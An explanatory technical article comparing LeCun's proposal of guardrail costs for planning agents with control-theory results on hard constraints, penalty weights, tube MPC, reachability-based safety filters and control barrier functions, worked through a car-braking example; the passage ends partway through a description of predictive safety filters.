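# Safety filters and hard constraints in model predictive control with learned dynamics

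## Guardrails as costs, constraints and filters in a planning system

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by planning a few steps ahead. The controller predicts where different action sequences would take the machine, picks the best one, carries out only its first part, and then plans again from the state the machine has actually reached. Many machines have states they must never enter, such as a car hitting a wall or a chemical reactor overheating. Engineers therefore add hard constraints, which every accepted plan must meet even if performance suffers, or a safety filter, a separate mechanism that checks each proposed action and alters or replaces it if it is unsafe.

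Safety filters and hard constraints both depend on a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Engineers traditionally derived this function from physics, but they increasingly fit it to data, producing a learned dynamics model. Such a model can be accurate across most of its data and still be badly wrong in a safety-critical manoeuvre, so it is unclear how much of the older safety theory still holds.

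In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed building general AI agents around the planning loop used in model predictive control. In later lectures, he used the name "guardrails" for safety terms in the objective that such an agent minimises. How far experience in control engineering supports this idea depends on which guarantees still hold when the model is wrong or the conditions are unfamiliar.

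### The planning loop

The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at a given step, and an action is whatever the controller can do next. If s(t) is the state at step t and a(t) is the action, the dynamics model f predicts the next state as s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)). The controller predicts a trajectory by applying f repeatedly over a candidate action sequence. The number of steps it looks ahead is the horizon. The objective assigns the trajectory a cost, usually the sum of the costs at each step.

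After finding a low-cost sequence of actions, the controller executes the first one, measures the new state and plans again. Replanning keeps prediction errors from accumulating because each new plan starts from a measured state. However, it can correct an error only if the machine is still able to recover from it.

When the observations are camera images, the model usually has two parts. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which presents a research software platform, describes a world model as an encoder plus a predictor. The encoder turns an observation into a latent, a compressed representation, and the predictor computes the next latent from the current one and an action. MPC uses this model while the system is running, whereas reinforcement learning, the main alternative, trains a policy (a rule that maps states to actions) over many trajectories. Planning while the system is running takes a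 lot of computation, and the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) identifies repeated runs of a large world model as a major obstacle to real-time control.

### A car, a wall and the safe set

Suppose a car is at distance d from a wall and moving towards it at speed v, with maximum braking deceleration b. Full braking brings the car to rest in v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The car can avoid hitting the wall by braking only if v² ≤ 2bd. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with braking of 5 m/s², stopping takes four seconds and 40 metres.

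The failure set is the set of states the system must never enter. For the car, these are the states with d below zero, where the front of the car would be inside the wall. The safe set contains the states from which some sequence of available actions avoids failure for ever. For the car, these are exactly the states where v² ≤ 2bd. A car 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s is not in the failure set, but it is also outside the safe set, because it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

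A planner with a short horizon can miss this. Suppose the car is 45 metres away at 20 m/s and the planner checks only for contact within the next second. If the car holds its speed, the predicted distance after one second is 25 metres, so the plan passes. But the car then needs 40 metres to stop and has only 25, so no new plan can stop it in time. The planner needs either a longer horizon or a rule about where a plan may end. Such a rule is the usual way to achieve recursive feasibility, meaning that a planner with an acceptable plan now will also have one at every later step.

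The car is an easy case because its safe set has a one-line formula. Most practical systems have no such formula, so engineers must compute or learn an approximation of the safe set.

### Penalty, hard constraint, filter

A guardrail cost is a penalty in the planner's objective. The planner minimises the task cost plus a weight w times the guardrail cost of the predicted states. Control engineers call this a soft constraint, because a plan that violates it incurs a finite penalty but is still allowed.

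The weight a guardrail cost needs depends on the form of the penalty and the size of the task reward. Suppose the task rewards the car by one unit for each metre further forward it stops, and the guardrail cost is x², where x is the distance by which the predicted stopping point lies beyond the wall. With weight w, the total cost is −x + wx², which is smallest at x = 1/(2w). A weight of 10 leaves an overshoot of 5 centimetres, a weight of 100 leaves 5 millimetres, and no finite weight eliminates it. A linear penalty, wx, puts the best stopping point exactly at the wall for any weight above 1, but its kink there is awkward for gradient-based planners. The designer also has to know the reward per metre to choose the weight. If a new task gives fifty units per metre, a linear penalty with a weight of 10 no longer keeps the car out of the wall.

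With a hard constraint, the planner minimises the task cost alone, but only over plans whose predicted states all have d ≥ 0. A larger task reward therefore does not change which plans are acceptable. However, in some states no plan satisfies the constraint, so the optimisation has no solution.

A safety filter acts on the planner's output and leaves the planner's problem unchanged. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and checks whether it lies in the safe set. If not, it switches to a backup policy, which for the car is full braking. With a check every tenth of a second, a car at 20 m/s covers two metres between checks. At 42 metres the filter lets the car continue, because 40 metres will still be enough to stop. At 40 metres it brakes. The filter doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it can work with a planner that nobody fully understands. Control barrier functions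 and shields are formal versions of this arrangement.

The designs also behave differently when a collision is already unavoidable, as it is for the car at 30 metres and 20 m/s. A planner with a hard constraint finds no acceptable plan and needs a fallback from outside the optimisation. A filter applies its backup policy, and the car hits the wall at 10 m/s. A planner with a penalty has the advantage of always returning a plan, but the plan depends on the shape of the penalty. If the penalty grows with impact speed, the car brakes. If the penalty is the same for any contact, every plan incurs it, and the task cost alone determines whether the car slows down.

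### LeCun's proposal

LeCun's 2022 paper describes an agent with modules for perception, a world model, a cost, an actor, a short-term memory and a configurator that adjusts the others to the task. In the planning mode, called Mode-2, perception estimates the current state and the actor proposes an action sequence. The world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module scores each state and adds up the scores. The actor then revises the sequence to lower the total, for example by following gradients back through the world model. When the cost is low enough, the actor sends the first action or first few actions to the machine, and the memory stores the states and costs for later training. LeCun calls this essentially MPC, except that the world model and the cost function are learned.

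Part of the cost stays fixed. The total has the form

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s),

where the IC terms are "intrinsic costs" and the TC terms form a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things the intrinsic cost measures. LeCun holds that this module must be immutable, closed to learning and to outside modification, so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour.

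But the configurator, which LeCun calls the "most mysterious" part of the design, sets the weights uᵢ so that the agent can pursue different subgoals at different times. The formula lets it set the weights on safety terms too. As the example of the car and the wall showed, a penalty restrains a planner only in proportion to its weight relative to the task. An immutable safety function therefore gives weaker protection if the configurator lowers its weight.

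In his MIT lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2023) defined guardrail objectives as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and separated them from the task objective. The planner applies guardrail costs to the entire predicted trajectory. A cost on the final state alone would accept a route that reaches a good state by passing through an unsafe one. In a Harvard lecture with the same title, LeCun (2024) presented the same scheme and repeated that it is "identical to Model Predictive Control". He also placed guardrails at every level of a hierarchical planner, so an agent planning a trip from New York to Paris would have them both for choosing transport and for walking down to the street.

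LeCun extends the idea to conversation. A dialogue system would plan a representation of its answer, with guardrail costs for properties such as factuality and toxicity, and then convert the plan into text. LeCun writes that cost minimisation "gives guarantees" and that such a system would not need fine-tuning on human feedback.

The comparison with MPC is accurate for the planning loop but less secure as a basis for guarantees. The well-known safety guarantees of MPC concern hard constraints, usually together with conditions on where a plan ends, whereas these diagrams show costs that the planner minimises jointly with the task cost. Minimisation alone guarantees, at best, that no other plan has a lower predicted cost. LeCun (2026) moved closer to the language of constraints in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University. He describes an agent that searches for actions that accomplish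 a task "subject to safety guardrails", and guardrail objectives that "implement safety constraints". The accompanying diagram still labels these objectives as costs, so it is unclear whether LeCun now intends them as conditions that no plan may break or as penalties that a large enough task reward can outweigh.

### Predictions outside the data

LeCun argues for world models partly on grounds of safety. He said in a lecture that an agent that acts without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). An agent that predicts them wrongly can also be dangerous. Suppose engineers fit the car's model on dry roads, where b is 5, and the car then meets ice, where b is 2. The car now needs 100 metres to stop, but the model still predicts 40. A penalty, a hard constraint and a filter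 that use this model will all let the car get within 40 metres of the wall at full speed, and it will hit the wall at about 15.5 m/s.

This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system meets in use and those in the data used for training or calibration. Ice is a shift that comes from the environment, but planners also cause distribution shift. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a planner queries its model on the states that candidate actions would reach, which generally lie outside the training data. The paper proves that the loss from planning with a wrong model depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans the planner considers. A low average error is therefore weak reassurance, because if the model wrongly predicts that some violent swerve will clear the wall at low cost, a search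 for low-cost plans is likely to find it.

To account for uncertainty, the world model in LeCun's designs can produce several plausible futures, and the planner can optimise for the average or the worst of them. If the model allows b to be anything from 4 to 5, worst-case planning keeps a distance of 50 metres at 20 m/s. Average-case planning may keep less, because it weights a collision by how often it occurs among the predictions. Neither method helps on ice, where b is outside the range.

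LeCun also lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve, including how to prevent bad plans in uncertain parts of the state space. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that future systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are, so that they can act on curiosity by taking actions with uncertain outcomes and learning from the results. Near the edge of a safe set, a controller needs to avoid such actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* describes reconciling learned models with formal control guarantees as a "critical frontier", and that work remains unfinished.

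### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. If the brakes always deliver a deceleration b of at least 5 m/s² and the sensors are exact, a filter that enforces v² ≤ 2bd, where v is the car's speed and d its distance to the wall, prevents a collision. The proof no longer applies if ice reduces braking below 5 m/s². Computational results address a separate problem, since a safe set can exist mathematically but take more time or memory to calculate than is available.

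Experiments test the assumptions and the software together, but only in the conditions the experimenters chose. If 300 independent trials produce no collision, the true collision rate in those conditions could still be about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Operating records from deployed systems come from real use, often over far more hours than any experiment. But trained operators, maintenance and restrictions on use also affect the results, so it is hard to tell how much the filter or constraint contributed.

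Arguments about general planning agents rest partly on analogy with these systems. The analogy can suggest mechanisms to copy and failures to expect, but it is weaker where the cases differ. The car's failure set is defined by a condition on one measurable number. For a guardrail against toxic or false answers, someone must first find a function that correctly identifies which answers are failures, whereas a theorem about braking assumes such a function is already known.

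## Theorems on constrained model predictive control

Control theorists usually assume the failure set is known and try to prove that a planner will never enter it. The basic proof assumes a perfect model. Later theorems allow prediction errors up to a stated size, though some counterexamples describe controllers that tolerate no error. Other theorems give the weight at which a penalty becomes as strong as a hard constraint.

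### The constrained problem

At each step the planner measures the state s and looks for actions a(0), …, a(N−1) that minimise

Σ ℓ(s(i), a(i)) + V(s(N)), summed over i = 0, …, N−1,

subject to

- s(0) = s and s(i+1) = f(s(i), a(i)), so the trajectory follows the dynamics model;
- (s(i), a(i)) ∈ Z, where Z holds the permitted pairs of state and action;
- s(N) ∈ T, where T is the terminal set, in which every plan must end.

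N is the horizon, ℓ is the cost of a single step and V is a terminal cost that estimates what happens after the plan ends. A plan that meets all the conditions is feasible. An ideal planner would look infinitely far ahead, but according to the standard textbook *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017), current computational methods cannot solve that problem in full generality. The terminal set is used to account for the time beyond the horizon.

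Without a terminal constraint, a planner can accept plans from a state outside the safe set. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from a wall, cannot stop in time if it can brake at no more than 5 m/s². A planner that looks one second ahead still predicts no collision, because even at constant speed the car would be 10 metres from the wall after that second. If the car does hold its speed, the optimisation then has no solution, because the car would travel 17.5 metres in the next second even under full braking. It hits the wall at about 17 m/s.

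*Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, describes the same problem in steering, where holding a wrong angle for a fraction of a second can make it impossible to stay on the road.

### Recursive feasibility

The usual remedy is to choose a terminal set T that the machine can stay in forever. Every state in T must be permitted, and for each one the designer must know a permitted backup action that keeps the machine in T. For the car, T could contain all states in which it is stopped in front of the wall, and the backup action is to keep the brakes on.

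The proof of recursive feasibility then takes four steps:

1. The planner finds a feasible plan a(0), …, a(N−1) that ends at a state s(N) in T.
2. The machine executes a(0). Because the model is exact, it arrives at the predicted state s(1).
3. The remaining actions a(1), …, a(N−1) are still permitted and still lead to s(N), but they make a plan that is one action too short.
4. The planner appends the backup action for s(N). This action is permitted and keeps the state in T, so the extended plan is feasible.

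The same argument applies at every later step, so if a feasible plan exists at the start, one always exists. The planner can choose a better plan than the shifted one, but if its solver fails to find any, it can continue with the shifted plan, so the feasibility guarantee does not depend on a perfect optimiser. The usual reference for this argument is the survey by Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), *Constrained model predictive control*. Designers commonly also require the terminal cost V to fall by at least the cost of the step under the backup action. The optimal cost then falls at every step, which proves that the system converges to its target as well as staying feasible.

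A larger terminal set allows a shorter horizon. If the car's plan has to end at a standstill, a car at 20 m/s needs a horizon of at least four seconds. If T contains every state from which the car can still stop (v² ≤ 2bd), one second is enough. At 45 metres and 20 m/s, the planner then accepts only plans that brake at an average of about 3.6 m/s² or more during that second. At 30 metres it finds no feasible plan and reports this immediately. However, this larger set is the car's whole safe set, and for machines whose safe set has no formula, engineers usually use a small terminal set and a longer horizon instead.

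*Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, by Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, proves that a sufficiently long horizon ensures stability and feasibility without a terminal set for linear systems with quadratic costs and convex constraints. The result covers any closed and bounded region strictly inside the safe set, but the required horizon depends on the region.

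*Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (Dennstädt, 2026) derives a guarantee from penalties in the cost function. These "funnel" penalties act on the gap between the system's output and a reference signal, relative to a limit that may vary over time. For a certain class of systems, Dennstädt proves that the optimisation stays solvable and the gap stays within the limit. A well-designed safety penalty can therefore provide a guarantee, but the class is restrictive because the system must have as many inputs as outputs and stable internal dynamics. The guarantee also requires enough available control effort. For funnel control, a related model-free method, Dennstädt notes that designers cannot calculate the maximum effort in advance without knowledge of the system. That would be a serious limitation for a car with fixed maximum braking.

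### Tubes around a plan

Step 2 of the proof fails on any real machine, because no machine reaches exactly the predicted state. Rawlings and colleagues warn that uncertainty can move the system to a state where the optimisation has no solution. The proof also requires exact knowledge of the current state, which they concede "rarely arises in practice".

Robust MPC assumes a bound on the model's error instead of a perfect model. The true system follows s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)) + w(t), where the disturbance w(t) can take any value in a known bounded set. The disturbance may be a gust of wind or an error in the model. A single plan can therefore lead to many trajectories. Control engineers call the set of these trajectories a tube, and every trajectory in it must satisfy the constraints.

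Rawlings and colleagues illustrate the construction with a system on a line, s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t) + w(t), where w(t) lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the state must never exceed 10 and the action must lie between −3 and 3.

The controller first plans as if there were no disturbance, which gives nominal states s̄ and nominal actions ā. If it simply executed ā, the errors would add up, and after 20 steps the true state could be 20 units from the plan. Instead it corrects half of the current error at each step:

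a = ā − ½(s − s̄).

The error e = s − s̄ then follows e(t+1) = ½e(t) + w(t). If the error is at most 2 now, it will be at most 1 + 1 = 2 at the next step, so the tube never extends more than 2 units to either side of the plan. The planner therefore tightens its constraints. It keeps the nominal state at or below 8 so that the true state stays at or below 10, and it keeps the nominal action between −2 and 2 because the correction can use up to 1 unit of action.

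No disturbance acts on the nominal system, so the shifted-plan argument applies to it unchanged. Rawlings and colleagues also prove recursive feasibility for a version that chooses a new centre for the tube at each step, provided the true state lies inside the new tube. Planning takes about as much computation as in ordinary MPC, because the engineer calculates the correction rule and the tightened limits beforehand.

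Tightening the limits can reduce performance substantially. In another of their examples, an object's position, its speed and the action are each limited to between −1 and 1, and disturbances of up to 0.1 affect both the position and the speed. The tightened limits are about ±0.45 for position, ±0.70 for speed and ±0.75 for the action, so a disturbance one-tenth the size of the limit removes more than half of the usable range of positions. Designers can recover some of this loss by tightening less in the first few steps of the plan, before errors build up.

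The method is much harder to apply to nonlinear systems, which include most machines modelled by a neural network. A single correction rule no longer keeps the tube at a constant width, and Rawlings and colleagues write that finding a suitable rule seems "prohibitively difficult". They propose a second MPC controller that steers the true state back towards the nominal trajectory, but choosing the tightened limits is still harder than in the linear case. The engineer must also supply a valid bound on the model's error, and finding one is a separate problem when the model is learned from data.

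If a disturbance exceeds the bound, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the nominal state is 8, the true state is 10 and a disturbance of 1.5 occurs while the plan holds its position. The error rises from 2 to 2.5, and the true state reaches 10.5. The error then shrinks back towards 2 if later disturbances return to the assumed range, or settles at 3 if they remain at 1.5. The violation stays proportional to the excess because this system is linear and its correction rule is stable, whereas a car that has crossed the edge of its safe set cannot recover in this way.

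Rawlings and colleagues therefore recommend fault detection and recovery procedures alongside robust MPC. In the lecture *Nonlinear model predictive control*, Rawlings (2025) said, "Every control system fails with large disturbances", and gave the tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant as an example. For such cases, *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under large disturbances* (2022) proposes a controller that allows constraint violations but limits their cumulative size, and that bounds the system's deviation in terms of the size of the disturbance.

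### Controllers with no margin for error

For linear systems with quadratic costs and linear inequality constraints, frequent replanning can absorb small errors without a tube. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, credit this result to Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2004), whose *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* also contains the best-known counterexamples for nonlinear systems. The controllers in these counterexamples work perfectly with an exact model but fail under arbitrarily small disturbances.

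Teel, in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, discussed the same phenomenon, and the textbook reproduces a short example of his. The state is a pair (x₁, x₂), the target is (0, 0) and the action u lies between −1 and 1. At each step,

x₁ becomes x₁(1 − u), and x₂ becomes u√(x₁² + x₂²).

The planner has a two-step horizon, and each plan must end at the target. When x₁ is not zero, the only plan that does so is u = 1, which makes x₁ zero, followed by u = 0, which makes x₂ zero. When x₁ is already zero, the planner sets u = 0 immediately. From (1, 1), the system moves to (0, 1.41) and then to the target.

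Suppose a disturbance adds 0.001 to both numbers at every step. After the first action the state is about (0.001, 1.415). Because x₁ is not exactly zero, the planner restarts its two-step plan with u = 1. It does this at every later step, so it never applies u = 0. After 1,000 steps the system is more than 2.4 units from the target, further than when it started. A smaller disturbance slows the drift but does not stop it.

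*Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) shows that state constraints, or terminal constraints combined with a short horizon, can cause a controller to lose convergence to its target. The optimisation can still have a solution at every step, so the controller may receive no warning. This can matter for safety if the target is a shutdown state that the machine has to reach.

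The cause in Teel's example is that the action jumps from 1 to 0 when x₁ reaches exactly zero. Stability proofs use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step until the system reaches its target. Rawlings and colleagues cite a theorem that a stable system stays stable under sufficiently small errors if and only if it has a continuous Lyapunov function. In MPC the optimal cost usually serves as the Lyapunov function, and constraints can make it discontinuous.

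MPC can tolerate small disturbances even when its optimal cost is discontinuous. *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC* (Allan and Rawlings, 2018) proves this for a system in which the action u changes one state variable by u and the other by u³. The optimal cost jumps along a curve, but MPC is still robust because one action takes the state into a region that the curve does not touch. Rawlings's lecture argues more generally that the controller is robust if the dynamics and costs are continuous and the shifted old plan still ends in the terminal set after a small disturbance. The textbook's version of this analysis constrains the actions and the final state but not the states in between, whereas a safety filter would constrain those states too. For that harder case, Rawlings and Wright point to a later result by Grimm's group, which restores robustness by tightening the state constraints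 progressively along the plan.

Even the favourable theorems are of limited use to someone with a particular model. The theorem based on a continuous Lyapunov function proves that some positive error is tolerable but does not specify how much, so an engineer who has measured a model's error at 2 per cent cannot tell from it whether that is small enough.

### When a penalty matches a hard constraint

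A disturbance can leave a planner with no feasible plan, so engineers often soften constraints on states. A soft constraint replaces g(s) ≤ 0 with g(s) ≤ ε, where the slack ε ≥ 0 measures the violation, and adds a penalty on ε to the objective. As the example of the car and the wall showed, a linear penalty can completely prevent an avoidable violation, while a quadratic penalty only reduces it. The theory of exact penalties gives the weight a linear penalty needs to prevent avoidable violations.

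In a simple example, a reactor's temperature will rise to 2 at the next step without cooling, on a scale where the limit is 1. If x is the temperature at the next step and the cost is the square of the cooling effort, the problem is to minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. The constrained optimum is x = 1.

At that point the slope of the cost is 2(1 − 2) = −2, so relaxing the limit slightly would reduce the cost at a rate of 2 per unit of violation. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint.

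A linear penalty charges w for each unit above the limit. For w below 2, the total cost is smallest at x = 2 − w/2, which violates the limit by 1 − w/2. Once w reaches 2, the violation disappears completely. A quadratic penalty, w(x − 1)², charges almost nothing for a tiny violation. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives

2(x − 2) + 2w(x − 1) = 0, so x = 1 + 1/(1 + w).

The violation is therefore 1/(1 + w).

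| Weight w | Violation with linear penalty | Violation with quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.01 |

Control engineers call a penalty exact if it gives the same solution as the hard constraint whenever that constraint can be met. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, brought the theory of exact penalties to MPC. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports that designers typically combine a linear term, which keeps the penalty exact, with a quadratic term, which discourages large violations. The paper states the exactness result for convex problems, in which any local optimum is also a global one.

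### What this implies for guardrail costs

A guardrail cost with a finite weight can therefore be as strict as a hard constraint, which is a point in favour of LeCun's proposal. But the required weight depends on the current state and the size of the task reward. If the reactor is heading for a temperature of 5 instead of 2, the multiplier at the limit is 2(5 − 1) = 8. A linear penalty with a weight of 4, twice what was needed when the reactor was heading for 2, now lets the temperature reach 3. MPC solves a new problem at every step, so the multiplier can change at every step. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023) study exact penalties for families of problems whose constraints depend on a parameter such as the current state.

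For a machine with a fixed job, an engineer may be able to bound the multiplier over every state and target the machine will encounter, and set the weight above that bound. There is no obvious bound for a general agent that accepts new tasks from users, especially if a configurator can rescale the costs. Using a very large weight instead has risks, since *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* shows by example that a large linear term can do harm. *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* describes choosing how far to soften a constraint as usually a matter of trial and error.

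In nonconvex problems, a penalty weight above the multiplier is also only guaranteed to prevent small violations. Suppose the reactor heading for 2 has a second option at x = 6, with a task cost of −29. A linear penalty with a weight of 3 prevents small violations, since 3 is more than the multiplier of 2. But the total cost at x = 6 is −29 + 3 × 5 = −14, and staying at the limit costs 1, so the planner chooses x = 6 unless the weight exceeds 6. Planning through a neural network is generally nonconvex, so a designer would have to consider large, unusual violations as well as small ones. A search that stops at a poor local optimum can also violate a limit that the best plan would respect.

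An exact penalty reproduces the behaviour of a hard-constrained planner, including its failure to account for violations beyond the horizon. The car at 30 metres and 20 m/s incurs no guardrail cost over the next second, so no weight will make a one-second planner brake. The guardrail needs a substitute for the terminal set, and the nearest one in LeCun's design is the trainable critic, which estimates costs beyond the horizon. Unlike a terminal set, which has a known backup action for every state in it, the critic provides only a learned prediction of those costs.

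## Theorems on filters that override an unsafe action

A safety filter checks the planner's output, so its protection does not depend on a penalty weight. Theorems give conditions under which such a filter keeps a system out of its failure set forever. All of them assume that the model is correct or that its errors stay within known bounds.

### Monitor, backup policy and intervention rule

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) divides a filter into a monitor that checks each proposed action, a backup policy, and an intervention rule for actions that fail the check. Some rules switch to the backup policy, while others change the action just enough for it to pass.

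The monitor may pass an action only if the backup policy could keep the system safe from every state the action might lead to, allowing for disturbances up to a stated size. Hsu and colleagues prove that such a filter keeps the system safe indefinitely, whatever planner proposes the actions, provided the backup action passes the check at the start. As in the proof of recursive feasibility, each action that passes leads to a state from which the backup policy is still safe, so the backup remains available at the next step, even if the system never needs it.

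The theorem holds even if the monitor rejects safe actions, so it also covers filters that block nearly everything. Hsu and colleagues describe prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic.

The least restrictive filter overrides an action only if it could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. Hsu and colleagues show that the best planner used with this filter performs as well as the best planner designed with the safety requirement built in. An engineer could therefore give the planner a new task without changing the filter. However, Hsu and colleagues add that nobody can compute this filter for most robots of practical interest.

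A filter that changes the input as little as possible at each step can still change it more than necessary overall. Wabersich and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose controller pushed it towards its limits for six seconds. A filter given all the controller's future inputs overrode them early and did not need to change them after 1.8 seconds. The practical filters they tested lacked this information and deviated much more in total from the controller's inputs.

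### The safety value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the least restrictive filter. It starts from a margin g(s), which is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive elsewhere. For the car approaching a wall, g is simply the distance d. The safety value function V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller acts as safely as possible and the disturbances are as harmful as possible. It satisfies

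V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) },

where a is the action and w is the disturbance. The value of a state is either its margin now or the best value the controller can secure for the next state, whichever is lower. A planner's objective usually adds up costs over time, so a good stretch can compensate for a bad moment. Taking the minimum rules this out, because no amount of clearance later can cancel a collision.

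To compute V, an engineer starts with V = g and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round looks one step further ahead. For a car 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, with maximum braking of 5 m/s² and one-second steps, the rounds give:

| Seconds of look-ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (metres) | 30 | 12.5 | 0 | −7.5 | −10 | −10 |

The value settles at −10 because full braking would stop the car 10 metres beyond the wall. For this car, the value settles at V = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the maximum braking deceleration. The largest safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero.

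The filter executes the proposed action if V at the next state will be at least zero under the worst disturbance. Otherwise it takes the action that maximizes this worst-case value. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, V is 10 and the car may continue. If the road could reduce braking to 4 m/s², V would be zero there and the filter would brake immediately. The idea of treating the disturbance as an opponent comes from the mathematician Rufus Isaacs, who studied games of pursuit at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s.

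Wabersich and colleagues also state that the system can stay indefinitely in any smaller set V ≥ ε with ε > 0. An engineer can therefore intervene slightly early to allow for numerical error. In their pendulum example, they used ε = 0.02 and computed V on a grid of 101 by 201 points, which took about a minute on a laptop. The pendulum has only two state variables, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables.

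The switching rule can also make a machine jerk back and forth. If the planner keeps steering the machine toward the boundary, control can alternate rapidly between the planner's action and the backup action.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) makes the filter intervene gradually. The engineer chooses a smooth function h that is non-negative on a safe set and negative outside it. The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

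dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows any increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.) If h starts at 10 and α is 1 per second, h will still be at least 3.7 after one second, and it can never fall below zero. With α = 0, h could never fall at all. Wabersich and colleagues credit the term on the right with making earlier barrier methods less conservative, because it lets a system approach the boundary as long as it slows down on the way.

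The function h is a valid CBF if every state in the safe set has an available action that meets the condition. The theorem states that any sufficiently smooth controller that always meets the condition keeps the system in that set.

At each moment the filter searches for the permitted action u closest to the proposed action u₀ by minimising ½‖u − u₀‖² subject to the limit on dh/dt. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably.

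For the car, let u be the deceleration and use h = d − v²/(2b), which is the same as the value function above. The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate −u, so

dh/dt = −v + vu/b.

Substituting this into the condition gives the required braking:

u ≥ b(1 − αh/v).

At 50 metres and 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², h is 10. The filter then requires 5 × (1 − 10/20) = 2.5 m/s² of braking if α = 1 and none if α = 2.

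If the planner never brakes, the filter starts braking when h falls below v/α. At 20 m/s this happens 60 metres from the wall with α = 1, 50 metres with α = 2 and 42 metres with α = 10. The least restrictive filter would not brake until 40 metres. A small α therefore gives a smoother ride, but it blocks actions that are still safe.

Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) simulate the same barrier in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, with a car that starts 8 metres from the wall at 6 m/s. With α = 2, the formula predicts braking from 6.6 metres, whereas a switching filter brakes fully from 3.6 metres. In the simulation, the car brakes earlier and more gently than with the switching filter, as predicted.

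A filter running on a computer can act only at intervals, which limits how large α can be. Hsu and colleagues require α to be less than 1 divided by the time between checks, so with a check every tenth of a second it must be below 10. Otherwise h could fall from positive to negative between two checks. In their proof they ignore the small error from treating the rate of change as constant over the interval, and they note that practical filters usually add a margin.

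### Distance is not enough

The hard part of using a CBF is finding a valid h. The distance to the nearest obstacle is usually not valid, because it doesn't account for speed and braking. It is easy to measure and is negative exactly when the system has failed, and it works well as the margin g in the reachability calculation, which does take speed and braking into account.

With h = d, the rate of change of h is −v, which does not depend on the braking u. The condition becomes v ≤ αd, and when the car is going faster than that, no u in the quadratic program can satisfy the condition at that moment.

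An engineer might repair this by adding speed, for example by requiring the car to stay at least one second's travel from the wall. This gives h = d − v, with d in metres and v in metres per second. Braking now appears in the rate of change, and with α = 1 the condition becomes

u ≥ 2v − d.

The formula would work if the brakes were unlimited, but with maximum braking of 5 m/s² it leads to a crash. Suppose the car approaches at 20 m/s and the planner never brakes. The filter requires no braking until the car is 40 metres from the wall, the last point at which full braking could still stop it in time. The filter then brakes gently at first and reaches the 5 m/s² limit at about 33 metres, when the car needs 36 metres to stop. The car hits the wall at about 20 km/h.

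This h is wrong because it is positive at some states outside the safe set. For a car at 30 metres and 20 m/s, h is 10 even though the car cannot avoid a collision. On the boundary, where d = v, the condition requires deceleration equal to v, so brakes limited to 5 m/s² can meet it only at speeds up to 5 m/s. Capping the required braking in software at what the brakes can deliver may hide the problem, since the controller keeps running although the theorem no longer applies.

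To detect the error, an engineer has to check the condition at every state in the claimed safe set, using the real actuator limits. The check is easy for h = d − v²/(2b), because the required braking never exceeds b while h is non-negative. Wabersich and colleagues report that it can be difficult for complex systems with many state variables, and that finding CBFs under input limits remains an open research question. Hsu and colleagues point out that a safety value function is itself a valid CBF when it is smooth enough, but an engineer still has to compute that function.

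### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter accepts an action only if it can find a plan that starts with that action and ends somewhere known to be safe, so it doesn't need a formula for the safe set. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) builds such a filter from the equations of MPC, but replaces the task cost with the distance between the plan's first action and the proposed one.

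At each step, their basic algorithm does the following:

1. It searches for an N-step plan that meets all constraints and ends in the terminal set, with a first action as close as possible to the proposed one. If it finds a plan, the machine executes the first action.
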